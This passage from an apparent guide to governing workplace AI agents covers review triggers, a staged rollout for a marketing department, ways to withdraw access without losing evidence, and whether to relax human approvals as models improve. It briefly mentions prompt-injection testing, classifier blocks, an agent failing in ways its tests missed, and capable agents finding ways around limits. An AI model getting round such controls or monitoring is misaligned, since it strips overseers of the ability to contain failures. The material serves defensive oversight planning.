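Every approval depends on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, so a company can identify its review triggers by asking which events would make each assumption false.

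| The approval assumed | Review when | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model | The model changes, or the supplier substitutes another | Repeat the tests with planted instructions |
| Certain tools and data | A connector gains an action, or the agent gets a new source or destination | Block the addition until someone reviews it |
| A particular environment | Sessions move from computers to the cloud | Attempt forbidden actions there |
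| Working limits | A forbidden action succeeds, or a supplier discloses a flaw | Remove the affected tool |
| Someone watching | Telemetry stops, alerts go unanswered or the agent's owner leaves | Suspend unattended tasks |
| Typical behaviour | Blocked attempts rise sharply, or agents begin giving each other work | Read the transcripts |

OpenAI's list of triggers covers new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments. It doesn't include new models, unless a more capable model counts as an increase in autonomy. Anthropic's emergency agent would have passed a review based only on tools, data and environment, so a new model should also be a trigger.

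Blocked attempts belong there too, even though they do no harm. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. But a company can't investigate every block. In the earlier example, 100 employees produced about 130 classifier blocks a day, nearly all of them false alarms. It would be more manageable to investigate when the weekly number of blocks jumps to three times its usual level.

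Scheduled reviews should back up these triggers, because some changes produce no alert. Harmonic Security suggests reviewing logs weekly, roles and the supplier's change notes monthly, and everyone's access quarterly. Under that schedule, a company that did its monthly check on 9 September would not have noticed the browser change for four weeks. Clinton makes a similar complaint about risk registers that companies review quarterly, and recommends automating them. Where software can read the agent's settings, comparing them daily with the approved settings would find most changes within a day.

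Taking access away also needs planning. Clinton recommends preparing three ways to do it: turning off all connectors for everyone, removing access from one group, and blocking the write tools of a single connector. They differ in speed. Turning off all connectors affects sessions already in progress, but a role change can take up to 15 minutes, according to Harmonic Security. Changes to the network allowlist apply only to new sessions, so a responder who removes a dangerous site must also stop the sessions already running.

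Some ways of withdrawing an agent's access also delete evidence. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack agent, removing a channel's settings also deletes its sessions and memory. Removing Claude from the channel in Slack, or setting the channel's version to "Off", deletes nothing, so either is a better first step during an incident.

### One department's path from Lockdown to Open

In this example, a 30-person marketing department at a company with an Enterprise plan wants an agent to write competitor briefs, plan events and send routine messages to suppliers. The department doesn't handle customer records. The thresholds below are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

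| Stage | The agent may | Evidence needed to move on | Event that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Do nothing | Logging works; all 20 tests of forbidden actions fail as they should; the agent has a named owner | Not applicable |
| Pilot: 8 people, 6 weeks | Read approved files and connectors, in Manual mode | 1,200 tasks with no forbidden action; responders stop a test task within 20 minutes | A forbidden action succeeds, or telemetry is missing for a day |
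| Controlled: 30 people, 12 weeks | Also draft email and visit ten approved sites, in Automatic mode | 3,000 drafts with no wrong recipient or confidential content; staff notice 10 of 10 planted alerts within 30 minutes | Confidential content appears in two drafts in a month, or a write tool appears without review |
| Open: 90 days, renewable | Also send email, browse outside a blocklist and use connectors that staff enable | A clean review every 90 days | Data reaches the wrong recipient, or a real alert waits more than 30 minutes |

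The company runs the 20 tests in a closed trial with test accounts, since it can't test an agent that is switched off. It also picks some of the eight pilot users at random so that they aren't all volunteers. Each user completes five tasks a day, for a total of 1,200 in six weeks. Even if the agent takes no forbidden action in those tasks, it could still take one in every 400 tasks on average. That risk is acceptable because the agent can only read and its users approve its actions.

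Under Controlled, the department runs about 9,000 tasks in twelve weeks. If a third of them produce a draft and all 3,000 drafts are clean, that would put the rate of bad drafts below about one in 1,000, provided staff read them. Some staff won't, so the security team should have someone else check a sample. Under Open, the agent would send about 12,500 emails a year, and a dozen could be bad without contradicting the evidence. A company might accept that for messages about stands and catering, but it shouldn't for customer records, and the finance department would need different evidence or a different posture.

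The alert test is also weaker than it looks, because staff who notice all ten planted alerts could still be missing about one in four alerts in general. Open relies heavily on staff responding to alerts, so the company should keep planting them after the move.

The browser's site lists and the egress rules apply to the whole company, so the administrator has to withhold the Chrome extension from other departments through roles, keep the built-in browser off altogether, and leave the egress rules unchanged.

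A reversal should remove only as much access as the failure requires, as OpenAI also advises. If the agent emails the wrong supplier, it goes back to drafting emails, and the department keeps its other access. If telemetry fails, the whole department returns to Controlled, because nobody can respond to events they can't see. To regain the lost access, the department fixes the cause, adds a test that reproduces the failure, and completes perhaps another 1,000 clean drafts.

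If every new model reset the count, the department might never reach Open, because the path takes more than four months and Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only two months apart in 2026. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the tests that take a day or so (forbidden actions, planted instructions and the emergency stop) and have a person check the new model's first 300 drafts. Enterprise administrators can keep the department on the old model until the new one passes, using a beta feature that controls which models each role may use.

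### Relaxing approvals as models improve

The case for relaxing approvals is that the weaknesses they addressed have shrunk. Injection succeeds less often against newer models, and in Anthropic's tests a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Users are also turning to automatic approval on their own. If a human reviewer adds delay and catches almost nothing, removing the approval step sacrifices little protection and frees staff for the few decisions where their judgement helps.

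The case against widening access for a better model is that improvement lowers the chance of a failure but not the harm one failure can do, and may even raise that harm. Harmonic Security points out that Opus 5 and later models can work with up to a million tokens, or units of text, at once, so a successful injection can reach far more material. Companies also tend to give a better agent more to do. If an agent sends 50 emails a day and one in 1,000 is bad, a bad one goes out about every 20 working days. If a new model reduces the rate to one in 5,000 but the company lets it send 500 a day, a bad one goes out about every ten working days.

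Test results are also an uncertain basis for removing a limit, since OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways its tests had missed. A cap on payments, or a rule that the agent can email only listed suppliers, would still restrict the damage from a failure nobody predicted. These limits don't depend on the agent's intentions, but they also need retesting because more capable agents may find ways around them.

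Better models and classifiers are a good reason to drop approvals for changes that people can easily undo. But limits on payments, outside messages and deletions should depend mainly on the possible harm, and the company should loosen them when that harm falls. For example, the marketing agent could safely send more email, whichever model it used, if the mail system held every outgoing message for ten minutes so that staff could recall it.

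A company can keep limits on an agent without having a person approve every action. If approvals for supplier emails have become a formality, the company can replace them with a list of permitted addresses and a daily cap. Staff would then approve only messages to new recipients, which are the ones they are most likely to read.
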